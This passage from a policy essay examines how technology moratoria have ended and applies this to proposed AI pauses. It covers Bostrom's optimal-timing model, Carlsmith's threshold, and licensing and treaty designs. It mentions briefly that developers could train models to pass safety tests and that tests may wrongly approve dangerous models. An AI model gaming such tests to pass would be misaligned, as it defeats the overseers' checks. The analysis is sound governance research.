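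The German moratorium is also a poor example of a restriction that survived because the danger had come to look remote, since the accident had made it look closer. The gas shortage after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022 was a better test. Parliament let the last three reactors run only three and a half months longer, without new fuel, and they closed on 15 April 2023, though replacing nuclear power had already meant burning more coal.

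In March 2026 Chancellor Friedrich Merz said that he regretted Germany's nuclear phase-out but that nobody could reverse it. According to *Merz*, a report by the Estonian broadcaster ERR, his party supports nuclear power but his Social Democratic partners don't, and he refuses to work with the far-right party whose votes he would need. World Nuclear News' *Former managers call for restart of German nuclear power plants* (2026) reports that a group of former plant managers told the government in June that a restart was still technically feasible. A restart becomes more expensive with every year of dismantling.

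### What separates the cases

The table compares the main cases. The entries on interests are rough judgements about how strongly people pressed for each outcome.

| Halt | Intended end | What happened | Graded rules afterwards | Evidence gathered during the halt | Pressure to lift | Pressure to keep |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, 1974 | When hazards were assessed | Ended after 7 months | Yes, relaxed from 1978 | A little | Strong | Weak |
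| Gain-of-function funding, 2014 | New policy within a year | Ended after 38 months, new pause in 2025 | Yes, later tightened | Mostly expert assessment | Moderate | Moderate, then strong |
| Nuclear tests, 1958 | One year, renewable | Broke down after 34 months | Partial ban in 1963 | Some, on detecting tests | Strong | Strong |
| Whaling, 1982 | Review by 1990 | Still in force | Designed but never used | Yes, on whale numbers | Strong in a few countries | Strong |
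| US block on embryo-editing trials, 2015 | Lapses yearly | Renewed repeatedly | No | Some, in laboratories | Weak | Strong |
| US supersonic flight, 1973 | None | Repeal ordered after 52 years | Noise standard ordered | Some, from test flights | Weak until the 2010s | Moderate |
| Seven oldest German reactors, 2011 | Three months | Never restarted | No | Yes, a safety review | Moderate | Strong |

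In both biology pauses that led to graded rules, the people who wanted to resume work helped write the rules, and an agency could adopt them without a new law. The whaling countries also helped design a graded rule, but they needed the votes of governments that had no whalers. In Germany, the utilities had to persuade a parliament that had already voted to close their plants. A pause therefore seems easier to end when the people who must approve its end stand to gain from it. Such a pause could also end too early, as critics of the 2017 rules on gain-of-function research thought had happened.

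Seven cases are too few to test this, especially as the table has almost as many features as cases, so many explanations would fit equally well. But counterexamples can still refute a general rule. The recombinant DNA halt shows that a pause need not become permanent. The whaling moratorium and the German review show that favourable evidence may not end a restriction, and the American provision on embryo editing shows that an expiry date may not either. Pauses also often ran longer than intended, as the bird flu, gain-of-function and 1992 nuclear test halts did, though the first two eventually ended.

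Lists like this also overstate how often pauses last, because long pauses are easier to remember than short ones. Suppose governments had imposed 100 pauses, of which 90 ended within a year and 10 lasted for decades. If writers remember 1 in 20 of the short ones and half of the long ones, their list will contain about five of each, and half of all pauses will seem to last when only a tenth did. Such lists leave out aircraft groundings, for example, which are usually short. American regulators grounded the DC-10 for about five weeks in 1979 after a crash in Chicago, and the Boeing 737 MAX for 20 months from March 2019 after two crashes. In both cases airlines wanted the aircraft back, and engineers could identify and fix a particular fault.

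Restrictions on things that few people wanted also distort the sample. Bans on human cloning have lasted for decades, but hardly anyone has tried to overturn them, and few parents would choose cloning if it were legal. For most of the time the supersonic ban was in force, no company had a suitable aircraft to sell. AI companies already earn tens of billions of dollars a year from their products, so bans that lasted because there was little pressure to lift them are weak evidence that an AI pause would last.

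## When a pause should end and what overstaying costs

The halts on whaling and on Germany's oldest reactors ran past the dates officials first set, but that does not show they lasted too long, because officials pick such dates before anyone knows how the research will go. When an AI pause should end depends on how fast the danger is falling and on what people lose while they wait.

Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives the most detailed answer to when a pause should end. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic but writes on this subject in a personal capacity, has since proposed a looser test that usually favours longer pauses.

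### The choice for people now alive

Bostrom asks what launch date would give people now alive the most years of life. He assumes that without superintelligence the average person has about 40 years left, or a yearly death risk, m0, of 1/40. He also assumes that superintelligence will cure ageing if developers launch it safely. Everyone would then face the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, m1, which is about 1/1400 a year, and would live for another 1,400 years on average. If the launch goes wrong, which has probability P, everyone dies at once.

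Suppose first that people must launch now or never. Launching gives them (1 − P) × 1,400 years on average and never launching gives them 40, so launching is better unless P is above about 97 per cent. Most people would find that conclusion alarming, partly because nobody has to choose between now and never. Safety researchers can use a delay to reduce P.

Bostrom therefore lets P fall by a fixed fraction g each year. In continuous time this is a rate r = −ln(1 − g), so a fall of 10 per cent a year gives r = 0.105. If P0 is the risk today and people wait t years, their expected remaining life is

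E(t) = (1 − e^(−m0 t)) / m0 + e^(−m0 t) × (1 − P0 e^(−rt)) / m1

The first term is the number of years they can expect to live during the wait. The second is the chance of surviving the wait, multiplied by the chance that the launch succeeds and by the 1,400 years that follow.

### The stopping rule

The best moment to launch is when one more year of waiting costs as much as it gains. A year of waiting lowers the risk by about rP, which is worth rP/m1 years of life, and people also live through the year itself. Against that, each person has a chance m0 of dying before the launch and losing the (1 − P)/m1 years it would have brought on average. The two sides balance when

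1 + rP/m1 = m0 (1 − P)/m1

Multiplying by m1 and solving for P gives the risk at which waiting should stop:

P* = (m0 − m1) / (m0 + r)

Bostrom's first appendix gives the best waiting time instead, as

t* = (1/r) × ln(P0 (m0 + r) / (m0 − m1))

This is the same rule, because t* is the time the risk takes to fall from P0 to P*. The formula also reproduces his table of best delays, apart from one entry in the web version of the paper. For a 95 per cent risk that falls by 1 per cent a year, the table has 14.3 years but the formula gives 31.4.

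P*, the level of risk at which to stop waiting, does not depend on today's risk. Two people who agree about the pace of safety research should therefore want to stop at the same level, even if one thinks a launch today would have a 20 per cent chance of killing everyone and the other thinks 99 per cent. If risk falls by 10 per cent a year, the first should want to wait 8 months and the second about 16 years. On these assumptions, even someone certain that a launch today would be disastrous has no reason to wait longer than about 16 years.

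The risk worth accepting, P*, is higher when progress is slower, because there is less to gain by waiting. It is about 3 per cent if risk halves every year, 19 per cent if risk falls by a tenth each year and 69 per cent if it falls by a hundredth. Slow research can therefore be a reason to launch earlier. Supporters of a pause are unlikely to accept this result, which depends heavily on counting only the people now alive.

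### A 50 per cent risk that falls by a tenth each year

Suppose that a launch today would have a 50 per cent chance of killing everyone, and that research cuts the risk by 10 per cent a year. Then P* is 0.0243 / 0.1304, or 18.6 per cent, and the risk takes 9.4 years to fall to that level. The table gives the results of other waits, with expected life rounded to the nearest ten years.

| Years of waiting | Risk at launch | Share of today's people still alive | Expected remaining life (years) |
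|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 100% | 700 |
| 5 | 30% | 88% | 880 |
| 9.4 | 19% | 79% | 910 |
| 15 | 10% | 69% | 880 |
| 20 | 6% | 61% | 810 |
| 27.8 | 3% | 50% | 700 |
| 40 | 0.7% | 37% | 540 |
| Never launching | none | 0% | 40 |

A pause somewhat shorter or longer than the ideal is only slightly worse. Ending it four years early or almost six years late reduces expected life by about 35 years out of 910, so a government that aimed for nine years and took fifteen would have done little harm by this measure. The losses grow after that, and between the twentieth and the twenty-eighth year, each extra year of delay reduces expected life by about 14 years.

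A pause longer than about 28 years is worse than no pause. By then the risk is almost gone, but half of the people who could have benefited from a safe launch have died, so the expected loss is the same as from an immediate launch with an even chance of disaster. A pause that never ends is far worse, because it leaves people with an expected 40 more years of life, compared with 700 under that immediate launch.

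Expected life also does not reflect that survivors of an overlong pause can still end it, whereas nobody can undo a launch that kills everyone.

### How much the figures depend on the assumptions

Bostrom varied the simple model's assumptions. If people care 3 per cent less about each successive year, the best wait in the example rises from 9.4 to 11.3 years. If life after a safe launch is also twice as good as life now, the best wait falls to 6.7 years, and if people are also averse to gambling with their lifespans, it rises to 8.4. So for research that makes steady progress, the best wait stays between about seven and eleven years.

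When research is slow, the best wait changes greatly with the assumptions. If the chance of disaster again starts at 50 per cent but falls by only 1 per cent a year, launching at once is best in the simple model. Adding the 3 per cent discount makes the best wait 29 years, and doubling the quality of life after launch brings it back to zero.

The death rate matters more than Bostrom's variations suggest. Carlsmith thinks 2.5 per cent a year is significantly too high, because about 60 million of the world's 8 billion people die each year, which is 0.75 per cent. At that rate the best wait in the example would be 20 years. But the rate can't stay at 0.75 per cent for decades, since the average person would then have 133 years left. The death rate among people now alive will start low and rise as they age.

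A compromise assumes that people's remaining lifetimes are spread evenly between 0 and 80 years, which keeps Bostrom's average of 40. The best wait is then about 14 years, and a pause becomes worse than no pause only after about 41 years. His constant death rate therefore exaggerates how soon overstaying becomes harmful, but correcting for this does not make an indefinite pause look good.

The largest assumption is the 1,400 years. Bostrom also considers a launch that adds only 20 years to the average life, so that people have 60 left instead of 40. Launching at once then gives an average of 30 years, since everyone dies half the time, and never launching gives 40. Waiting almost 20 years is best and gives about 50. A permanent pause would be modestly worse than that but better than no pause. Anyone who doubts that superintelligence would bring very long lives can therefore worry much less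 about ossification, at least as far as lifespans are concerned.

An average also hides conflicts between people. In the example, Bostrom's rule implies that someone with a life expectancy of ten years should want to launch after about four months, while someone with sixty years left should want to wait almost 13 years. He points out that the old, the sick and the poor generally have the most to gain from an early launch.

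### When capable AI is decades away

In the example so far, developers could launch superintelligence today. If they can't, a pause adopted now would stop them from developing it, and the pause's effect depends on how far away superintelligence is.

A ten-year halt can raise or lower expected life, depending on how far away superintelligence is. If risk starts at 50 per cent and falls by 5 per cent a year, the slower of the two rates that Bostrom assumes for research done before such systems exist, a pause should end when the risk reaches about 32 per cent. If superintelligence is ready today, the risk is well above that point, and the halt raises expected life from 700 to about 770 years. If it is 20 years away, the risk will have fallen to 18 per cent by the time it arrives, and a halt that delays it to year 30 lowers expected life from about 710 to about 610 years.

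The comparison assumes that researchers learn at the same pace with or without a halt. A halt might speed them up by bringing money and attention to safety, or slow them down by leaving them without better systems to study.

Bostrom's fuller model supports the same conclusion, because he assumes that risk falls much faster for about a year once researchers have the finished system. If that system is 20 years off and today's risk is 50 per cent, he finds it best to pause for about four to eleven months after it is built. If the decision-maker can also change the arrival date, the best launch date is 16 to 19 years earlier. Someone who shares all his assumptions and expects a long wait for capable AI should want to speed up its development and pause only once it is built.

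That result depends on the faster research happening and on someone being able to pause at the end, when the system is most valuable to its owner. If governments can pause only early or not at all, his preferred plan isn't possible.

People also lose less at first from an early pause than from an overdue one. If superintelligence is due in 2046, a halt that begins in 2027 doesn't deprive them of its benefits for the first 19 years. Until then, they go without the next few generations of weaker AI and whatever those would have done for medicine, science and ordinary work. Bostrom's basic model counts this loss as zero, because it keeps death rates and quality of life constant until superintelligence is launched. He doubts that AI just short of superintelligence would lower death rates quickly, because new treatments need long trials and then have to reach billions of people. Such AI could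 also raise death rates, for example by helping people make biological weapons, and in that case an early pause would save lives.

Over two decades, though, weaker AI might change how long it makes sense to wait. Bostrom imagines that people become confident that ageing will slow by 90 per cent within five years, without superintelligence. It might then make sense to wait 50 years to launch, since most people could expect to live to see it, and the delay would carry a risk of death equivalent to less than ten years at present rates. A pause broad enough to block medical AI would give up this possibility and keep death rates high, so more people would die in each later year of waiting.

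An early pause that lasts for decades could also make the eventual launch more dangerous, although in the model risk can only fall. Chips and methods may keep improving while development is stopped. This overhang of unused computing power and techniques would allow a sudden jump in capabilities when the pause ends. Bostrom lists this among the ways a pause can go wrong. In the extreme case, he writes, the pause lasts until people can run dangerous models on ordinary consumer hardware, and nobody can control them.

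### What the model leaves out

Bostrom counts only people alive now, and he says so in his subtitle. In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Haggstrom finds this hard to excuse in someone whose earlier work helped make the welfare of future generations central to debates about extinction. He accuses Bostrom of leaving himself a way to disown his reckless conclusions as mere results of a calculation.

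If future people count, whether a pause ever ends matters far more than whether it ends late. Bostrom argued in 2003 that very long delays in technology can be worthwhile if they make extinction less likely, because the people who might live later vastly outnumber those alive today. On this view, a pause that lasts 40 years instead of 10 is a small loss, but one that never ends could be an enormous loss, since it might deprive all later generations of what superintelligence would have made possible.

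Counting only people alive today also becomes stranger the longer the wait. By Bostrom's figures, about 40 per cent of them will have died within 20 years, while children born in the meantime are not counted, even though a failed launch would kill them too. One reader commented on the paper that, by the same reasoning, every earlier generation should have gambled everything on a slim chance of immortality.

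Bostrom replied that he doesn't endorse the restriction as a complete view of ethics, but thinks it may be one component of a better view and worth studying separately. He also thinks governments already act more as if they care about present citizens than as if they care equally about everyone who might ever live, and he mentions the debts they leave to their successors. Another reader cited a survey by Schubert and colleagues, in which people did not find human extinction uniquely bad when asked in the plainest way. But someone can care less about future people than about living ones and still be horrified at the thought of there being none, so neither point is much support for giving future people no weight.

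Other critics object to measuring a life by its length and quality. Jan Kulveit, in the same discussion, pointed out that people also want things such as a world they can understand, and that they want the world not to end. Haggstrom guesses that the average person, if asked, would reject even a 1 per cent risk of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 in exchange for a chance to live to 1,000. People often answer such questions differently when the choice is real, but 1 per cent is far below the 19 per cent in the example.

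Haggstrom also thinks that a solid majority of the world's population should consent before anyone launches superintelligence. He accepts that requiring everyone's consent would amount to a ban. Bostrom's paper doesn't discuss consent, but he replied to a similar complaint that one can analyse how a choice would affect people's interests without settling who should make it. He compared this to a surgeon telling a patient the odds, but the comparison works only if the patient then gets to decide.

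### Carlsmith's threshold

Carlsmith also weighs the benefits of each year of delay against the harms, but he counts civilisation's future as well as individual lives. His two background risks are a 0.75 per cent chance that an average person dies in a given year and a 0.1 per cent yearly chance that a catastrophe unrelated to AI, such as an engineered pandemic or a nuclear war, destroys humanity's future. The second risk adds up to about 10 per cent over a century.

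He argues that even if safe superintelligence would remove both of these risks entirely, another year of delay is worthwhile as long as it cuts the risk from AI by some minimum amount, between 0.1 and 1 percentage point. Someone who cares mainly about humanity's long-term future should use a minimum near the bottom of that range, and someone who cares mainly about living people should use one near the top.

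Bostrom's rule, in the same terms, would end the pause in the example once a year of research cuts the risk by less than about 2 percentage points. A threshold of 1 point would end it after about 15 years, with the risk down to 10 per cent, and a threshold of 0.1 point after about 37 years, with the risk down to 1 per cent. A 30-year pause would be worse than no pause by Bostrom's measure but too short by the most cautious version of Carlsmith's, so two people who agree on every fact about AI could disagree about whether a given pause had ossified.

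Carlsmith expects several years of delay to be worthwhile, and possibly quite a bit longer, but he doubts that anyone could hold back AI for decades and does not conclude that governments should aim for 37 years. He cites an estimate that the computing power needed for a given level of performance has halved about every eight months. At that rate, a secret project with a tenth of a leading developer's computing power would catch up in a little over two years if the leader made no further progress. Progress would probably be slower during a pause, but once unapproved projects are close behind, another year of waiting adds less safety and the case for lifting the pause gets stronger.

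He also warns supporters of a pause against setting very high absolute standards for ending it, such as a formal proof of safety or overwhelming consensus. He says some of them talk as if restraint would be worthwhile even at a risk of 1 per cent or less, without asking how fast the risk was still falling.

Suppose, in the same example, that the risk from AI has fallen to 1 per cent and is still falling by a tenth each year, but officials insist on 0.1 per cent. Reaching that level would take another 22 years and remove 0.9 percentage points of AI risk. If Carlsmith's background figure is right, humanity would meanwhile run a risk of about 2.2 per cent from everything else. If superintelligence would have removed that risk, waiting would be worse even for someone who cared only about future generations.

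No one can measure the risk from AI to within ten percentage points, let alone a tenth of a point, and serious people's estimates run from almost nothing to almost certainty. An official applying either rule would have to judge whether last year's research had made much difference.

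## What AI pause and licensing proposals say about lifting restrictions

Because the risk is so hard to measure, anyone drafting a pause has to choose some other sign that it should end. Campaigners and legislators have mostly specified exactly what should stop, but they have been much less precise about what would allow it to resume.

### Exit conditions in the main proposals

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called for a halt of "at least 6 months", during which companies and independent experts would write shared, externally audited safety protocols that made systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". The letter said governments should impose a moratorium if the companies did not stop quickly. It set no maximum length for the halt and did not specify who would decide whether the protocols were good enough.

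"Beyond a reasonable doubt" is the standard for a criminal conviction. The institute cited the OECD's principles on AI as a precedent for this standard, but those principles set a much weaker test, that a system should not "pose unreasonable safety risk". Driving is a reasonable risk because people value getting around, but nobody could show beyond reasonable doubt that a car will never kill its driver. Officials who applied the OECD's test could weigh benefits against risks, and might end a pause years earlier.

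The letter also lists technologies that society had already paused, among them human cloning and human germline modification. Most countries that banned those still ban them, so a critic could use the list to argue that pauses don't end. Nine days later, the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) gave a better example, the recombinant DNA halt, which was lifted. The institute also conceded that the reforms it wanted would "undoubtedly take longer than 6 months", and reassured critics that six months was too short for other countries to catch up. That reassurance would not apply to a pause that lasted until the reforms were finished.

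No leading company announced a pause in response to the letter. When the six months ran out, the Future of Life Institute published *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023), and the campaign began calling for lasting rules.

The Future of Life Institute's next major appeal, the *Statement on Superintelligence* of October 2025, is one sentence long. The signatories want a ban on developing superintelligence until most scientists agree that people can build it safely and keep it under control, and until there is "strong public buy-in". Read strictly, the statement would permit governments to lift the ban once both conditions were met but would not oblige them to. It sets no date for lifting the ban and does not specify who would decide whether scientists agree. The 2015 summit's condition for embryo editing also left this unspecified.

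Public buy-in can at least be measured. *New statement calls for not building superintelligence* reports that in the campaign's polling, 64 per cent agreed with the statement and 5 per cent favoured the status quo. But public opinion can change for reasons unrelated to safety. If AI were costing people their jobs, they might oppose superintelligence even after researchers had made it safe.

The most detailed plan is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025), by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. It proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would forbid training runs above 10²⁴ operations, require approval for those between 10²² and 10²⁴, and restrict research that leads towards superintelligence. The halt would last as long as necessary, "potentially decades".

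They leave the exact terms for lifting it open to debate, but suggest four conditions:

- Alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems pursue the aims people intend, have a "years-long track record" of solving problems.
- Experts agree that methods for aligning superintelligence work.
- Governments have strong controls on misuse and on the spread of dangerous AI.
- A single, globally monitored project exists to develop AI cautiously.

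World leaders might add requirements on unemployment, concentration of power, geopolitical instability and misuse.

Each condition is sensible, but a long list is hard to complete. Suppose each of the four had an 80 per cent chance of being met within twenty years, independently of the others. Governments would then have about a 41 per cent chance of meeting them all. With four more equally difficult conditions, the chance would be about 17 per cent. The conditions are probably not independent, since a world that met one might be better at meeting others, so the real odds would be higher. Adding conditions would still lower them. Scher and colleagues point out that people who do not worry about misaligned AI may support a halt for other reasons. Those people would make a halt easier to start, but they would also want a say in when it ended.

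Researchers would also have to earn the track record on systems that the agreement still allowed, and its limit of 10²⁴ operations is slightly less than developers used for several near-frontier models of 2025. Success with such systems would be weak evidence about superintelligence. The monitored project might supply better evidence, but the plan makes it a condition for lifting the restrictions, so it might not exist until late in the halt.

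An Executive Council would govern the agreement, with the United States and China as its first members. Scher and colleagues want few members so that the council can change the rules quickly. Two governments can agree faster than the whaling commission could reach a three-quarters majority, but either could also block a change. Scher and colleagues also acknowledge that the halt may not last as long as needed, because leaders may one day have to weigh the risk of someone else's secret project against the risk of abandoning the agreement and building superintelligence themselves.

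American bills have clearer procedures for lifting restrictions. In September 2025 Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed requiring companies to take part in a Department of Energy testing programme before deploying an advanced AI system. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. The Sanders–Casar bill would instead keep its pause in force until a new department was ready to review models. Amodei has suggested that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to build the next one. Few proposals set a short, fixed period like this.

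| Proposal | Who decides | On what evidence | By when | If nobody decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute, 2023 letter | Companies and outside experts, or governments | Protocols that make systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt" | No sooner than six months | Unclear |
| Future of Life Institute, 2025 statement | Nobody named | Scientific consensus and public buy-in | No date | Ban continues |
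| Scher and colleagues | World leaders, probably through the council | Research record, consensus, controls, a monitored project | No date, perhaps decades | Halt continues or the agreement collapses |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Congress | Whatever Congress finds persuasive | Seven years | Programme ends |
| Sanders–Casar bill, pause only | The new department | Staff, rules and a review process in place | No date | Pause continues |

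Under most of these proposals, restrictions continue if no one acts. Only the Hawley–Blumenthal bill requires supporters of its restrictions to act to keep them, and it restricts companies the least.

### Bostrom's three kinds of pause

Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* ranks a leading company's own pause as the least likely to become permanent, a government moratorium as more likely, and an international prohibition as the most likely.

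A company that stops by itself needs no agency or inspectors, so no institution would defend the pause once a competitor catches up. If the evidence of danger were very strong, that competitor might agree to stop too, which would extend the pause without any law. The weakness is that the leading companies are only a few months apart. If a launch has a 50 per cent chance of disaster and a company has a three-month lead, research that cuts the risk by 10 per cent a year would lower it to about 49 per cent. At the 70 per cent a year that Bostrom assumes just after very capable systems exist, the risk would fall to about 37 per cent, so most of the danger would remain in either case.

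Bostrom thinks that permitting development once it met safety standards might be better in theory than a moratorium, but he expects officials to have trouble writing sensible criteria with enough precision. A national moratorium would probably exempt national security work, which would push AI development into the armed forces.

An international ban could close that exemption, but it would also leave no country to demonstrate the benefits the others were forgoing. Bostrom suggests a more modest agreement if American and Chinese projects are equally advanced. Both would suspend large training runs for a finite period, perhaps with inspectors checking that their biggest data centres were idle.

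Bostrom's ranking is a judgement, and it depends more on enforcement than on the number of countries. Scientists everywhere observed the recombinant DNA halt, yet it ended within months. Three governments joined the 1958 halt to nuclear tests, but none could enforce it on the others, and it broke down. The whaling ban has lasted, but Norway and Japan had ways out and used them. There is no good historical example of the case that worries him most, a worldwide ban that nobody can escape.

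### Green-lighting, or halting first

Carlsmith wants any regime of restraint to include green-lighting, a procedure for approving the next stage of development once it meets stated safety standards. He favors checks at every new level of capability, and standards that officials can adjust if, for example, unapproved projects are catching up. He thinks it is misleading to imagine one long pause in which researchers solve the problem, followed by a return to racing.

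One reason is that he doubts governments could keep a total stop in place for decades, because leaders change, countries leave agreements and nobody can easily check whether a rival is secretly improving its algorithms. He thinks that if time is short, researchers should spend it working on real AI systems, with AI doing much of the work, which a total stop could prevent. He also thinks governments are less likely to adopt a regime that has no serious plan for approvals or harmless uses.

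Within one country, he thinks green-lighting could work much as it does in aviation, where the Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft without making any. A company would submit a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the next step is safe, to a regulator that builds no AI of its own. The regulator would keep the company's secrets, and competition would otherwise continue.

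This arrangement would be difficult between rival countries, because the safety case may contain the applicant's most valuable technical secrets. An international body would need Chinese and American staff, and each government would expect the other's staff to report home. Leaks could speed up secret projects, which would shorten the time that the pause could safely last. Countries could share the secrets openly, but the leader would give up its lead. They could look for neutral inspectors, or use AI to check a safety case without revealing its contents, though nobody has shown that this would work. One powerful country could also impose the rules and approve only its own projects, a concentration of power that Carlsmith counts among his main worries about restraint.

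Supporters of halting first think this complexity is a reason for everybody to stop and settle the rules for restarting once the situation is stable. A total stop is easier to explain and negotiate. It is also easier to check, because inspectors need only determine whether a large training run is happening, not whether it is safe. Alignment research can also reveal how to make systems more capable. Scher and colleagues add that nobody can reliably predict at what scale dangerous abilities will appear, so limits should be conservative from the start. Some who are very pessimistic about present methods would use the time to make human researchers more intelligent, which Carlsmith expects would take more than a decade if it relied on altering biological brains.

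Carlsmith accepts that a pure halt might still be worth having, at least at first, if further progress were dangerous enough. The halt-first view is strongest on how to start a pause but gives little help with ending one. Countries that postponed the argument over approvals would have that argument later, after each had spent years wondering what the others were doing in secret.

A halt with no approval process could also collapse as safety research succeeds. In an example from Carlsmith, a country that rushes ahead alone runs a 50 per cent risk of extinction, while the eventual risk is 10 per cent if both rivals hold back. The country values a world it leads at 1, a world in which neither side dominates at 0.7, and extinction at 0. Holding back is worth 0.9 × 0.7, or 0.63, and rushing is worth 0.5, so it holds back. If research cuts the risk of rushing to 30 per cent, rushing is worth 0.7,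 and breaking the pause becomes rational despite the remaining risk. Sanctions could change this calculation, as could a rule that let both countries move forward together.

### Devices for ending a restriction

A sunset clause worked as intended for the American ban on assault weapons, which Congress passed for ten years in 1994 and let lapse in 2004, though polls found that most people wanted to keep it. By contrast, Congress gave sixteen of the Patriot Act's surveillance powers an expiry date in 2001 and made fourteen of them permanent in 2006. Legislators can also renew an expiring provision without looking at the evidence, as with the yearly one on embryo editing. Carlsmith mentions sunset clauses for a different purpose, to keep an international AI body from entrenching itself. Such a clause could end the body's emergency powers but leave the limits on training in place.

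A scheduled review requires someone to examine the evidence by a certain date, but it does not itself lift restrictions. It works best if the reviewers can act on what they find. Under the Montreal Protocol on chemicals that damage the ozone layer, expert panels report at least every four years, and the member countries can then change the timetable by vote, without ratifying a new treaty. They have mostly used this power to tighten the timetable. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), an early draft of a worldwide AI moratorium, borrows from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, whose members agreed in 1968 to decide after 25 years whether to continue it. In 1995 they extended it indefinitely. They had good reason to, since the danger remained, but an AI treaty with the same clause could also become permanent at its first review.

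A numerical trigger switches a rule on or off when some quantity passes a fixed value, so nobody has to make a judgement at the time, but the value can go out of date. American banks must report cash transactions above $10,000, a figure that stayed the same for more than fifty years while inflation cut its value by about seven-eighths, so the rule caught ever smaller sums in real terms. Congress handled company mergers better by having officials raise the reporting threshold as the economy grows, which they have done since 2005.

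An AI rule based on computing power covers more projects as computing gets cheaper, but it also lets through more capable models. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power needed for a given ability falls by two-thirds every year. After five years at that rate, a training run just under the limit would produce a model that takes 243 times as much computing power to train today. Raising the limit to spare small companies would then let through far more dangerous models, and lowering it would restrict more ordinary work. This is the main reason Scher and colleagues want to restrict research as well. A trigger based on safety tests would avoid the problem, but developers could train models to pass the tests.

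Legislators can also decide whether companies must prove safety or regulators must prove danger. A company that wants to test a new drug on people may start 30 days after applying unless the Food and Drug Administration objects. To sell the drug, it has to prove that the drug is safe and works. The stricter rule applies to the step that exposes more people. For dietary supplements, Congress put the burden of proof on the agency, which took until 2004 to ban ephedra, a stimulant linked to more than a hundred deaths. An official who had to prove that an AI system was dangerous might be able to do so only after a disaster.

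A softer version leaves the burden on developers but limits how much they must prove. In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) examine how American courts might treat an approval system for AI. They advise regulators to define clearly what a developer is entitled to and when. If the law says the agency "shall" approve a model that passes listed tests, a developer has grounds to sue when refused, whereas "may" lets officials keep adding tests. Mark and Scher also think the First Amendment probably protects algorithms, though not a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training. That could matter because in 1965 the Supreme Court ruled that film censors had to license a film or go to court within a short, fixed time. Mark and Scher worry, too, that administrative procedure may not keep up with AI, and that an agency unable to update its tests might have to approve models that pass outdated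 tests.

A mandate to count forgone benefits addresses the lopsided blame that makes officials cautious. In the earlier example of a technology that would save 50 lives and might kill 1,000, officials who counted 5 per cent of the forgone lives refused unless the chance of disaster was below 0.25 per cent. If a mandate made them count half, they would accept any chance below 2.5 per cent. The Federal Aviation Administration reasoned this way in 2005, when it decided not to make parents buy aircraft seats for babies because the extra fare would lead some families to drive, which is more dangerous. It had good statistics on road deaths, but nobody has comparable figures for the cures that an unbuilt AI might find, and the companies best placed to estimate them would profit from a high number. The mandate could become a formality, or lead officials to rely on optimistic guesses.

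Graded licences let a developer do more as evidence accumulates. California's regulator issues separate permits for testing a self-driving car with a safety driver, testing it without one and offering it to the public. In October 2023 it suspended Cruise's driverless permits after one of the company's cars dragged a pedestrian, but Waymo, a competitor, kept operating. A product can also stay at an intermediate grade for years. Since 1992 the Food and Drug Administration has approved some drugs on early signs of benefit, on condition that the company completes further trials, and some companies have taken many years to do so. The two limits that Scher and colleagues propose are a simple form of grading, although their top grade is a ban.

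An outside body could order an agency to relax a rule, or make the decision itself. In 1978 Congress created a committee of senior officials who could exempt projects from the law protecting endangered species. It granted exemptions in only two cases in its first forty years, because applying was difficult and the members risked the same blame as the agency. Congress did better with surplus military bases, which members had fought to keep in their own districts. An independent commission drew up a list of bases to close, and the closures went ahead unless Congress rejected the whole list. Five rounds between 1988 and 2005 closed more than a hundred large bases. That arrangement would suit an AI restriction that survived because of local interests, but it would be dangerous if the restriction survived because of real uncertainty, since legislators would find it hard to stop the commission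 if it was wrong.

### Leaving too soon

Each of these devices can also end a restriction that people still need. If a legislature has a 10 per cent chance of failing to renew a rule each time, through deadlock or distraction, a rule that needs renewing every year has about a 35 per cent chance of lasting ten years, compared with 81 per cent for one renewed every five years. Green-lighting carries a similar risk. If a safety test wrongly passes a dangerous model 5 per cent of the time, and developers submit ten such models, there is about a 40 per cent chance that at least one passes. Limiting resubmissions, or making the tests independent of one another, would lower that chance but also slow down safe models.

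Of the two errors, keeping a restriction too long is easier to correct, because officials can lift it the next year. Scher and colleagues want a halt before anyone trains a dangerous system, because afterwards governments would have to control everyone who ran it, which would require much more intrusive inspection. If a company had published the system's weights, governments could not recall them.

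The same difference suggests using different approval rules for different steps. A company that runs a model only on its own computers can switch it off, so a licence for that could reasonably take effect by default after a fixed period, as long as the regulator can suspend it. Training a much more capable system, or publishing its weights, is far harder to reverse and should need explicit approval. That decision should still have a deadline, and a named person should have to give reasons for refusing, so that a developer can at least challenge a refusal. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill instead sets one expiry date for the whole programme, including the rules Congress would most regret losing.

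## Would AI restrictions persist as nuclear ones did?

A procedure for ending a restriction works only if someone wants to use it. After 1978 no utility applied to build a new American reactor for almost thirty years, so the NRC was under little pressure to change its reactor rules. AI companies would probably press much harder to have restrictions lifted, but officials may find AI more frightening than a reactor.

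### How alike the two technologies are

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Most concern the early years of the atomic bomb, rivalry between states, or treaties and inspectors. A smaller group covers domestic safety rules, and in Hatz's summary those writers ask how regulators can prevent harm and learn from incidents. There is little discussion of whether the rules might outlast their purpose.

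The writers Hatz reviewed often warn that AI differs from nuclear technology because it is software, it changes quickly, private companies lead it, and no event like Hiroshima has made governments agree about the danger. Private leadership does distinguish AI from nuclear weapons. In 2023 companies built 51 notable AI models and governments built two, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024). But private companies have also owned most American power reactors, so in this respect AI is more like nuclear power than nuclear weapons.

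The last column of the table gives a rough judgement of whether each feature would make an AI restriction last for more or less time than the nuclear ones did.

| Feature | American nuclear power | Advanced AI | An AI restriction would last |
|---|---|---|---|
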